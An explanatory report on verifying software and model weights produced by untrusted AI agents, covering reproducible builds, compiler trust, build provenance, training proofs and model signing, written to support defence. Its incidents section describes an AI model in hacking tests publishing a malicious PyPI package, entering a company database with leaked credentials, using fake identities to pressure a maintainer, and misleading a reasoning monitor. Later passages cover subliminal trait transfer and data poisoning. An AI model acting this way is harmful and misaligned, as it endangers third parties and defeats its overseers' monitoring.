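|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Would miss it | Would expose it | Would miss it |
| XZ Utils | Would probably miss it | Would expose it | Would miss it |
| Notepad++ | Would miss it | Would expose it | Would expose it |

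Rebuilding works well in these cases because each project's source was cleaner than the file its users received. It would not have exposed the problem at Volkswagen, whose cars contained exactly the software the company meant to ship. The SolarWinds case is the better comparison if the company in the server example worries that outsiders might tamper with its agent's library, but if it doubts the agent itself, the agent is comparable to Volkswagen.

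### Malicious code from AI agents

In the summer of 2026, two organisations reported that AI agents had tried to get malicious code onto strangers' computers. Both did so during tests of hacking ability. The organisers had told the agent to break into a simulated network and had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes one such artifact, a Python package. According to its instructions, the model, Claude Mythos 5, had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. The model wrote a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software, hoping the fictional target would install it.

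The package got past PyPI's registration process and was available for about an hour before the registry's automated defences removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic (2026) later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to look for malware. One of these scanners leaked its credentials while running the package, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

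PyPI caught and removed the package, but nobody learned from this that an AI model had made it. Anthropic discovered that only on 24 July, when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which turned up in August in a set of records it had left out. Even an organisation with full transcripts of its agents' work can therefore undercount incidents.

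Closing the internet connection would have prevented the incident. A monitor watching the session would also have had plenty of time to intervene, since the model settled on its plan within the first 70 actions and published the package only after about 1,400. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old records, those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed it because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

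Anthropic at first accepted the same explanation, writing in its July report that the model believed it was in a simulation. The later assessment withdraws much of that claim. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the session on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for only about 1% of its actions. An agent's own account of why it made an artifact is weak evidence of its reasons, and a company should still check the artifact when the explanation is reassuring.

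The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes the other case, a near miss in which an agent, again running Mythos 5, proposed malicious code to a public open-source project in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access. The agent used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

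The code failed its check because people examined it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the proposal contained malware. Two accounts that the agent had created then argued with him, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the proposal.

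This supports the rule that an agent should deliver source code, since the student and the maintainer could both inspect the proposed change. However, AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The XZ maintainer had faced similar pressure to share control of his project from accounts that investigators suspect were fake. A company's reviewer would have an advantage over the student, because the reviewer would know that the code came from an agent.

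AISI's own checks were slower. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI is now adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

The two reports also give counts, but these don't estimate how often an agent would put malicious code into a library that a customer had asked for. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's first search found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI gave its agents open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have obtained it. Most of AISI's 19 recorded actions came from one connected line of activity, and some of its agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means.

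The July incidents also matter for testing in sandboxes. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models did not need a vulnerability because their environment was not isolated, though everyone assumed it was. A company that runs an agent's library in a sandbox should confirm from inside the sandbox that the network is closed, monitor the connection during the test, and keep working credentials out of it.

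## Software practice on source requirements and reproducible builds

Debian, a Linux distribution run by volunteers, already applies the rule that outside producers deliver source code and a trusted machine builds it. Its developers upload source, and only binaries compiled on Debian's own machines can enter the next release, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026). A developer's computer therefore can't add anything to a released binary that isn't in the source, but the compiler on Debian's machine still could.

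### Clean source and a bad compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) described a C compiler that he had altered to put a secret password into Unix's login program. The altered compiler also passed the change on to new versions of itself, even when it compiled clean source. Someone could have read all the source code of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong, and recompiling both with the altered compiler would have reproduced the problem.

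Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have altered an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead, and that such alterations would be harder to detect at lower levels.

The company in the server example has less to fear from this than Thompson's moral suggests. It probably got its compiler from a Linux distribution before the agent started work, so the agent had no chance to alter it. The company would have more reason to worry if the agent could write to the build machine, or if AI agents had helped maintain the compiler.

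### Compiling the compiler twice

For 25 years there was no practical way to detect an attack like Thompson's. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) analysed a method that Henry Spencer had suggested in an online post in 1998. Suppose the company wants to check the binary of its compiler, A. It has the source code for A and for A's *parent*, the compiler that supposedly produced A. It also has an unrelated compiler, T.

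1. The company uses T to compile the parent's source, which gives it a new copy of the parent.
2. It uses the new parent to compile A's source, which gives it a new copy of A.
3. It compares the new copy of A with the existing binary, bit for bit.

```
parent's source  -->  [ T ]           -->  new parent
A's source       -->  [ new parent ]  -->  new A
new A            -->  identical to the existing A?
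```

The new parent file will usually differ from the original, because T chooses different machine instructions. But both carry out the same source code, so they should translate A's source in exactly the same way. If the existing A contains something that its source doesn't, the comparison in step 3 will fail.

Wheeler proved formally that if the two files match and certain assumptions hold, A's binary does what its source specifies. The main assumptions are as follows:

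- T, and the machine it runs on, must contain nothing that would affect these two compilations. T may be slow, and it may even be malicious in other ways.
- T must support every language feature that the parent's source uses, and give each one the meaning that the source relies on.
- The parent must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input.
- The company must have a trustworthy way to obtain the files and compare them.

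A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because one of the assumptions may have failed. Wheeler therefore recommends first trying to regenerate A with its original parent. In his experience this often fails, because many organisations don't record everything they would need to repeat a build.

He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The method complements a proof like CompCert's, which covers the compiler's source but not the binary that runs. It doesn't show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

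Butler and Finelli worried that separately written programs that vote on a result would share mistakes. This objection applies less to Wheeler's method, which fails only if compiler T contains an attack that produces the same corruption in compiler A. That is unlikely if unrelated groups wrote the two compilers, but the method would be much less reassuring if the same agent had written both.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

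Wheeler's method checks an existing compiler. *Bootstrappable builds* avoid the need for one by starting from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. Each program then builds a slightly more capable one from readable source. The ready-made binaries at the start of this chain, called the *binary seed*, are the part people have to trust without having built it.

GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, once needed a seed of about 250 megabytes. In 2023 its developers announced that they could build their packages starting from a 357-byte program that does little more than turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Guix uses this program to build better tools of the same kind, then an assembler, a simple C compiler and eventually GCC.

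Besides the 357 bytes, the developers still had to trust a Linux kernel, a processor and a ready-made interpreter of about 25 megabytes that ran the build steps. Even so, a specialist can check 357 bytes in a way that would be impossible for 250 megabytes.

### Why two builds of one source differ

Bootstrapping and double compiling both involve exact comparisons, and ordinary builds often fail them for harmless reasons. Many build tools write the current time into the output file, so two builds a minute apart will differ. Some include the source folder's name. Others process files in whatever order the operating system lists them, which can vary between machines. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps as by far the most common cause, followed by build paths.

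Each cause has a simple remedy. Build tools can use the date of the last source change instead of the current time, and the Reproducible Builds project has defined a standard setting, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, that passes this date to them. Build tools can also sort file names before using them and leave folder names out of the result. The project maintains a test tool called disorderfs that helps find programs that still depend on file order by deliberately varying the order in which the file system lists files.

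These details matter because a harmless difference can conceal a harmful one. If every rebuild differs from the published file, nobody will investigate one more difference. The XZ backdoor benefited from this kind of noise. Once the harmless differences are gone, any that remain deserve attention. The comparison can also fail because of changes made after the developer has finished. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

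### How much software people can rebuild exactly

Linux distributions have made most of their packages reproducible, but PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, is far behind. Levsen gives figures for Debian as of 9 May 2026, and Flock to Fedora's *Status of Reproducible Builds in Fedora* (2025) gives an estimate for Fedora. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues of two tools that automatically rebuild PyPI packages.

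| Software | Identical when rebuilt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 14 (in preparation), for standard PCs | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian 13, for standard PCs | 95.6% | Levsen |
| Debian 13 security updates, for standard PCs | 82.7% | Levsen |
| Fedora | about 90% | Flock to Fedora |
| Popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the tool | Reproducible Builds |

The low figure for security updates comes from only 15 failing source packages, so it could change quickly. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports more than 98% for Debian 14 on every processor type, which conflicts with Levsen's figures of 91% to 92% for two of the less common types.

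Debian has recommended reproducible packages since 2017. In May 2026 its release team began blocking new packages that its rebuilding service cannot reproduce, along with updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that already failed can stay for now. In *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) invites maintainers to request an exception if they cannot fix a package. Fedora's *Package builds are expected to be reproducible* sets a goal of at least 99% of packages, with a bug report for each failure. Reproducible Builds (2025) reports that SUSE has made reproducibility an official goal for its enterprise Linux.

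Debian runs two kinds of reproducibility test. One varies the build conditions to expose hidden dependencies, and 95.4% of Debian 14 packages for standard PCs passed it, according to Reproducible Builds. The other uses a record of the original build environment to recreate the file that Debian distributes. Gevers says the second test is the one that matters to users, because it shows them whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they have installed.

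However, the second test normally repeats the build with the same compiler version. If that compiler contained an attack like Thompson's, both builds would contain it and the files would match. A matching rebuild is good evidence that nobody tampered with one build machine, but ruling out a bad compiler requires Wheeler's method or a bootstrapped compiler. Users also have to trust whoever does the rebuilding. Levsen asks his audience whether they want to put all their trust in him, and encourages others to run their own rebuilding services. Debian has five or six so far.

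The Python figures matter more for the server example, because an agent that writes Python will probably use packages from PyPI. Cannon (2026) says in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that PyPI has no defined way to perform a reproducible build. He thinks it could support reproducible builds without extra work from the people who upload packages. Even a record of the tools used to build each package would be useful, because it would show which packages were built with a tool later found to be compromised.

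Most of the Python mismatches seem harmless. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a program that applies fixed rules to discard differences that don't matter. Under these rules, 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds from equivalent source and 78.9% of the other's were equivalent to the published package. A company that accepts these results also has to trust the rules, which could in principle discard a difference that does matter.

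It can also be hard to tell which version of the source to rebuild. Developers usually tag each release in the project's history, but Li, Jiang and colleagues found that matching releases to source by tag failed for 15% of 2,984 popular Python packages. Their alternative matches them by comparing file contents. Both studies appear in the Reproducible Builds report for July 2026.

The same report describes how reproducibility declines with age. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, an app store for open-source software, had earlier confirmed as reproducible. They built 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the versions could be reproduced. About three-quarters of the build failures occurred because dependencies, the outside packages that a program needs, were missing. A company that keeps source for a future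 audit should therefore also keep copies of the dependencies and the compiler.

### What a signed build record attests

A company that can't repeat a build can ask for a signed record of it. SLSA, the specification for such records, defines three levels for builds above a starting point of no guarantees:

| Build level | What the record attests | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody described how the package was built | The producer can easily forge the description |
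| 2 | A hosted build service produced and signed the description | Someone with enough access to the build may tamper with it |
| 3 | The service also isolated the build from others and kept its signing key away from the build steps | The service itself may be compromised |

The level matters when an agent is the producer. At level 1, the agent could write the record itself. At level 2, the service signs the record, but the agent may control the script that runs there. Level 3 is meant to stop a hostile build script from getting the signing key or interfering with another build, so it is the first level designed for a producer that the company doesn't trust.

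None of the three levels requires the source to be benign. An agent could write a backdoor into ordinary C, build it on a level 3 service, and receive a valid record. SLSA has since added separate levels for how a project manages its source, and the highest requires a second person to approve each change. That person could notice the backdoor, but a signature doesn't show how carefully they looked.

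### Stores that demand readable code

Browser extensions can often read everything on the pages a user visits, so the stores that distribute them have good reason to inspect their code. On 1 October 2018, Google banned obfuscated code from new extensions in the Chrome Web Store, though it still allowed minified code, and gave existing extensions 90 days to comply. It said that more than 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions it blocked contained obfuscated code.

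The 70% figure doesn't show how suspicious obfuscation was, because that also depends on how common it was among harmless extensions. Obfuscation would have been ten times as common among the blocked extensions if 7% of harmless ones had used it, but twice as common if 35% had. The figure also leaves out malicious extensions that Google failed to catch.

In June 2019 Google reported that the rate of malicious installations had fallen by 89% since early 2018. The ban may have contributed, but these figures don't isolate its effect. They include months before the ban began, and during the same period Google also greatly increased its number of reviewers and stopped other websites from installing extensions directly.

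Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also banned obfuscated extensions in 2019, but its rule for minified and other machine-generated code is stricter than Google's, which lets developers submit the minified version alone. Mozilla's developers must also provide the original source and build instructions, so that a reviewer can rebuild the extension and compare the two. This is close to what the company would want from its agent.

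Both rules make review easier but do not ensure that it succeeds. In December 2024, attackers deceived an employee of the security company Cyberhaven and published a malicious version of its Chrome extension, which passed the store's review.

### Skipping the source altogether

At a meeting of his company xAI early in 2026, Elon Musk predicted that by the end of the year people would no longer bother with coding. "The AI will just create the binary directly," he said, according to Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?* *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* reports that he also claimed AI could produce more efficient binaries than any compiler.

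The deadline is almost three months away, but the prediction looks unlikely to come true by then. When Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) revisited it in June, the new development was Anthropic's report that AI writes most of the code merged into its systems. That code is still source code, which developers can read and compare with earlier versions. Musk has since made a broader forecast, reported in The Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'*, which covers coding among many other tasks. It concerns how well AI will do the work, so it could come true even if AI continues to produce source code.

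Some people would keep the source but stop reading it. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes their view with the slogan "source code is the new assembly code". They argue that programmers stopped reading compiler output long ago and rely on tests instead, so they could eventually treat an agent's code the same way. The argument has some force, since people who approve an agent's work often miss problems in it, and the amount of code is growing faster than anyone can read it.

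The comparison with compilers fails when the agent's instructions are vague. A compiler receives a program that already determines what the output should do, so a tester can tell when the output is wrong. An instruction like "Make the service faster" leaves many decisions to the agent, such as what to do with a malformed request or how long to keep a customer's data. People can read and question those decisions in source code, but they would first have to recover them from a binary.

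The case for skipping the source is much stronger where a complete specification exists, as for a GPU kernel proved equivalent to a readable program. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much software will ever have such a specification. An agent that could write complete specifications would help, but people would then have to read the specifications.

Source is also useful after deployment. Kai Lin Woon, an associate professor at the University of Malaya interviewed by Machine Design, thinks AI may eventually make programming languages obsolete, though he doubts it will happen by the end of 2026. He points out that people still have to understand, update and fix software. If a fault appears in the agent's library after a year, a company with the source can look for the cause, correct it and rebuild. With only the binary, the company would have to analyze the compiled code, as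 Contag and colleagues did with Volkswagen's firmware.

An audit after deployment can't undo harm already done, and an agent's source doesn't help if the company loses it or can't match it to the running program. But storing source costs almost nothing, so even a company that doesn't plan to read it has little reason to throw it away.

### Speed, volume and the agent's library

Requiring source could make the agent's library slower. SuperCoder's average speedup over GCC was 1.46. With that speedup, a calculation that takes 10 milliseconds in the compiler's version would take about 6.8 milliseconds in the agent's. That average comes from short competition programs, and the gain for a large library could be much smaller.

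The company could keep some of this speed. People sometimes maintain short pieces of assembly by hand, so a source rule could allow the agent to write its most heavily used function in assembly, with comments and an equivalent version in C. A tester could compare the two versions on many inputs, and a reviewer would have only one difficult function to read.

The more serious problem is the amount of code. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer's account based mostly on writing Python with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, reports that the agent commonly wrote two to three times as much code as necessary. In one session it wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and the developer then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. Some of the code's abstractions matched the subject so poorly that a reader had to trace several layers to find out what a function did,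 although the names were not gibberish.

This is one person's experience, but it shows how source code can itself become opaque. Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 200 lines an hour. A 2,000-line library would take 10 hours, and a version two and a half times as long would take 25. If the company has set aside two working days, the reviewer can finish only the shorter version. A useful source rule would therefore limit length as well as form, and the company could return needlessly long code just as it would obfuscated code.

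Other models, such as the judges that Zhang and colleagues used on GPU kernels, can do some of the reading. The company could use such judges to choose which parts a person reads first, but finding no errors this way would not justify skipping the rest, because nobody knows how many errors the judges miss.

For the library, the company should ask for the source, the build instructions and a list of exact dependencies. It should review the build instructions as carefully as the library, because they are a program that runs on its build machine, and the XZ backdoor depended on such an instruction. The company should also reject compiled code embedded in source files, which Lin and colleagues found in some of their agents' submissions. It can then build the library with its own compiler on a machine that the agent can't reach, with the network disconnected so that the build can't download anything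 not on the list.

The dependencies are the weakest part of this procedure. If the agent's 2,000 lines rely on 40 packages that come from PyPI as finished binaries, the company has built only a small part of the program from source. It can rebuild those packages too, but at current rates fewer than one in five would match the published file exactly. It would have to investigate the others or accept a looser comparison. Choosing packages from Debian or asking the agent to use fewer packages would make exact checks much easier.

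## Provenance of trained weights

The company can rebuild the agent's library from source, but the small language model the agent trained has no source code. The nearest substitute is a record of the training. That record's usefulness depends on whether anyone can confirm it and how much people can learn about the model from an accurate one.

### The ingredients of a model

An agent that fine-tunes a model combines five ingredients, and each has some claim to be part of the source:

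| Ingredient | Can a person read it? | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, if there is little enough of it | Nobody can repeat the training or look for bad examples |
| Training code | Yes | Nobody knows what the agent did with the data |
| Settings, such as the size of each training step | Yes | The same code and data give a different model |
| Random seed, the number that fixes the order of the examples and other random choices | There is nothing to read | A repeated run gives different weights |
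| Starting checkpoint, the weights that fine-tuning began from | No | There is nothing to fine-tune |

The starting checkpoint is hard to trace because it is itself an opaque artifact with its own data, code and settings. It also usually accounts for most of what the model has learned. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a "chain of trust" in which each training record comes with a record for the checkpoint it started from, back to a model that began with random weights. For the company's model, that chain soon reaches a public model that somebody else trained at great expense.

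### Two attempts at a definition

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, which describes source code as the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify a program. When the organization began work on a definition of open-source AI, "nobody had a clear answer" about what that form was for an AI system, according to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published in 2024.

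The new definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". Developers must list the training data that others can obtain. They may withhold data they cannot share, but must describe all the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. According to All Things Open, the legal reason for this compromise is that European law lets developers train on some copyrighted material that they may not redistribute. Requiring the data itself would also exclude models trained on medical records.

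Counting the weights as source makes sense for people who want to change a model, because they usually continue training from the existing weights. It is less helpful to a reviewer, who can read a program's source code but not a model's weights. Comparing the delivered model with a "substantially equivalent" one is also a poor check for a backdoor, because the two would differ in nearly every number anyway.

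In Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), Mo Zhou proposed that models released without their training data or training program should not count as free software, which would exclude them from Debian's main archive. Eight developers seconded the proposal. Another developer said a main argument against it was the cost of hosting the raw data. The developers also disagreed about whether training resembles compilation. Aigars Mahinovs compared training to forming an expert opinion from experience, but Simon Richter objected that language models have no knowledge separate from their representation of language.

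Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, writing that the community was "underprepared to vote". Hartman withdrew an alternative the same day (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025). Debian adopted a resolution on AI in August 2026, but it concerns contributions that people write with AI tools. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* quotes the resolution's requirement that contributors understand, review and test such work.

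Another proposal on the Debian mailing list (2025) would have treated models like other precompiled files, which people must be able to regenerate using only Debian's tools. This comes closest to the reproducible builds that Debian now expects of ordinary packages. However, it requires only that somebody could regenerate the model, and regenerating weights rarely produces an identical file.

### Why retraining gives different weights

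Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order of additions can change a sum. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps about seven significant digits, and near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Therefore

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1,$$

$$100{,}000{,}000 + (-100{,}000{,}000 + 1) = 0.$$

The bracket in the second line should equal −99,999,999, but the nearest available number is −100,000,000, so the 1 disappears.

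A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of threads. Different chips split it differently, and delays in reading memory can also change the order of addition. The resulting errors are tiny, but they build up because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

Jia and colleagues repeated a complete training run of ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, using the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The distance between the original and new final weights was 95.5% of the distance between models trained independently from different starting weights. After a single repeated step, the difference was about 0.1% of that baseline distance. Switching on the software's deterministic operations reduced the 95.5% to 57%, but made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not produce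 a similar reduction for the larger ResNet-50.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got better results in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. When they fixed the software version and seed and turned on deterministic operations, they could repeat a run exactly on the same type of GPU, but not on a different type. The company could therefore rent the type of GPU that the agent used, repeat the fine-tuning and hope for an exact match, which would be strong evidence that the agent's record is complete. But a company that has retrained the model can deploy its own copy instead of the agent's, just as it can deploy a library it has compiled itself.

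Running a finished model can also give different results from the same input. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave a model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. A server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order in which numbers are added, which changes how they are rounded. With kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. That slowdown may be acceptable during an investigation, when the company wants to reproduce one bad answer exactly.

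### Checking the record by repeating parts of it

Retraining a large model to check its training record takes too much computing, so researchers have looked for checks that take less. In the proof-of-learning scheme of Jia and colleagues, the trainer saves checkpoints and lists the examples used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the record if each repeat ends close enough to the next checkpoint. The trainer needs no extra storage if it already saves a checkpoint after every pass through the data. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as honest training.

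Other researchers soon disputed this. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that an earlier refutation worked only against a weakened version of the scheme, but they then produced their own forgeries, which passed verification and took a fraction of the computation needed for training. Several of them had helped design the scheme, which makes their refutation more convincing. They concluded that a provably robust version requires a better understanding of how deep learning finds its solutions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to cheating and scaling to large models as unsolved.

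Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to verify which data went into a model. Their main test relies on a model's short-term memory for its training examples. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and for an example $d$ they calculate

$$M(d) = \text{average loss on unseen texts} - \text{loss on } d.$$

$M(d)$ rises sharply just after the model trains on $d$ and then fades. A verifier can therefore take 1% of the examples, calculate $M$ for each at the saved checkpoints, and check whether each rise occurs at the point in training listed in the record.

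The trainer also has to derive the random seed from the dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset then produces a completely different order of examples, so a dishonest trainer can't easily search for an innocent dataset that leads to the same weights.

These tests exposed most of the false records that Choi and colleagues tried, including some that joined two training runs together or left out data. Added data is harder to detect because the verifier can't test for examples it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues caught one addition of about 25 million tokens, equal to 5% of a 490-million-token segment, by retraining the segment. They acknowledge that the method misses small additions and therefore cannot detect inserted backdoors.

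Srivastava and colleagues chose to repeat the whole run, but only if somebody disputes it. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The trainer calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. This removes most of the differences between chips. When a value falls close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer logs the direction.
2. An auditor repeats the training on another type of GPU and copies the logged direction in the close cases.
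3. Both compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, for the weights at regular intervals. They combine these into a single hash for the whole run.
4. If the two combined hashes differ, the parties search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons.
5. A judge repeats only the disputed stretch and decides who was wrong.

The method gave identical weights on three types of GPU. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step, although the trainer had to log about 20 megabytes of rounding decisions. One honest auditor is enough to expose a false record, but the auditor must have access to the data and the weights. The method has not yet been adapted to training spread across many machines.

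An exact match rules out changes an agent made to the weights after training, which a test of the data might miss. If the company also chooses the seed, the agent loses the control over training that known methods of planting undetectable backdoors require.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a trainer convince others that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A proof of training would remove the need for an auditor who sees the data, but it takes a long time to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of a network with 10.1 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues quote 22 minutes for the same system. At 882 seconds per step, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about 10 days to prove. If proving time grew in proportion to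 the number of weights, the same run on the company's billion-weight model would take nearly three years to prove.

Adapters may reduce the computation needed for proofs because training changes far fewer numbers. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists VeriLoRA, a 2026 system for proving adapter fine-tuning.

Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score instead of its training history, so the length of the training run doesn't affect the proving time. The trainer publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves what the committed model scores on them. The estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. These estimates are sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs, and nobody has timed a complete proof.

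Despite the paper's title, this does not prove how the trainer made the model, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance or safety. It could help a customer who has to rely on a supplier's secret model, but the company in the server example has the weights and can run the test itself.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What a pass establishes |
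|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | 23 million weights | Repeating selected steps | Little, because cheap forgeries also pass |
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion | 1.3% of the training compute, plus any retraining | The model probably trained on most of the stated data |
| Repeating disputed runs (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 1.2–1.4 times the usual time for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor | The stated ingredients produce exactly these weights |
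| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per training step | The trainer carried out each proved step correctly |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 131 seconds, however long the training | The model gets the stated score |

Some recent chips offer a simpler alternative, a protected mode in which the chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this mode slows training, and that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

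### Signed models

Model signing takes much less computation than any of these proofs, and it is the only method here ready for routine use. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software, which it developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, in April 2025. The software computes a hash of every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. A recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, so changing a single weight makes the check fail.

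Publishers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a free service that means they don't have to protect a key for years. Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity through an existing account, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log. Publishers can check the log to see if someone else has signed in their name.

Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025. Adoption elsewhere seems low, though there is no good recent count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) included Hugging Face and found signatures on only a small share of uploads. The study predates OpenSSF's software and counted signed changes to the files, so it is only a rough guide to signed models today.

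A signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show what data the model was trained on, which checkpoint it started from or how it behaves. SolarWinds' customers received a validly signed backdoor, and an agent with access to the company's account could sign a bad model. Signing is more useful for the starting checkpoint, because the company can confirm that the agent began with the public model and not an altered copy. A signature can't confirm that the agent delivered the model it trained, because an agent that submits somebody else's model, as some did in PostTrainBench, can sign that too.

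### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Even if a company has a complete and truthful training record and somebody reads every example, the model could still have learned something that no reader would find. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

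Students also picked up worse traits in the same way. One teacher had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Its student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with none for the original model. Other language models could not reliably detect the trait in the data.

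The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights, or very similar ones. Lists from one model family generally had no effect on a model from another. A short calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher's then change by a small amount $a$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, so that the teacher's outputs change by about $Ja$. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, changes the student's weights by

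$$b = \eta\, J^{\mathsf T} J a,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The product of the two changes is then

$$a \cdot b = \eta\, \|Ja\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student had started from different weights, its own matrix would replace $J^{\mathsf T}$, and the product could be negative. The argument covers only one small step, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect persists over thousands of steps.

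Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* and found it fragile. It depended on a small number of tokens where teacher models with different preferences would have produced different tokens. Excluding these from training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

This matters to the company because agents often use language models to write training data. A useful record must therefore include both the text of each example and the model that wrote it. The company could require the agent to generate its data with a model from a different family than the one it fine-tunes. This requirement is easy to check if the platform keeps the log, and on present evidence it would prevent most transfer of this kind. The student could still learn bad habits that are visible in the text, but a reader can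 look for those.

### A few bad documents among millions

Reading every example is possible only for small datasets. Lelle's poisoned adapters learned from fewer than 600 examples, which one person could read in a day or two. The public model that the agent started from may have learned from hundreds of billions of tokens, and very few of them need to be bad to poison it.

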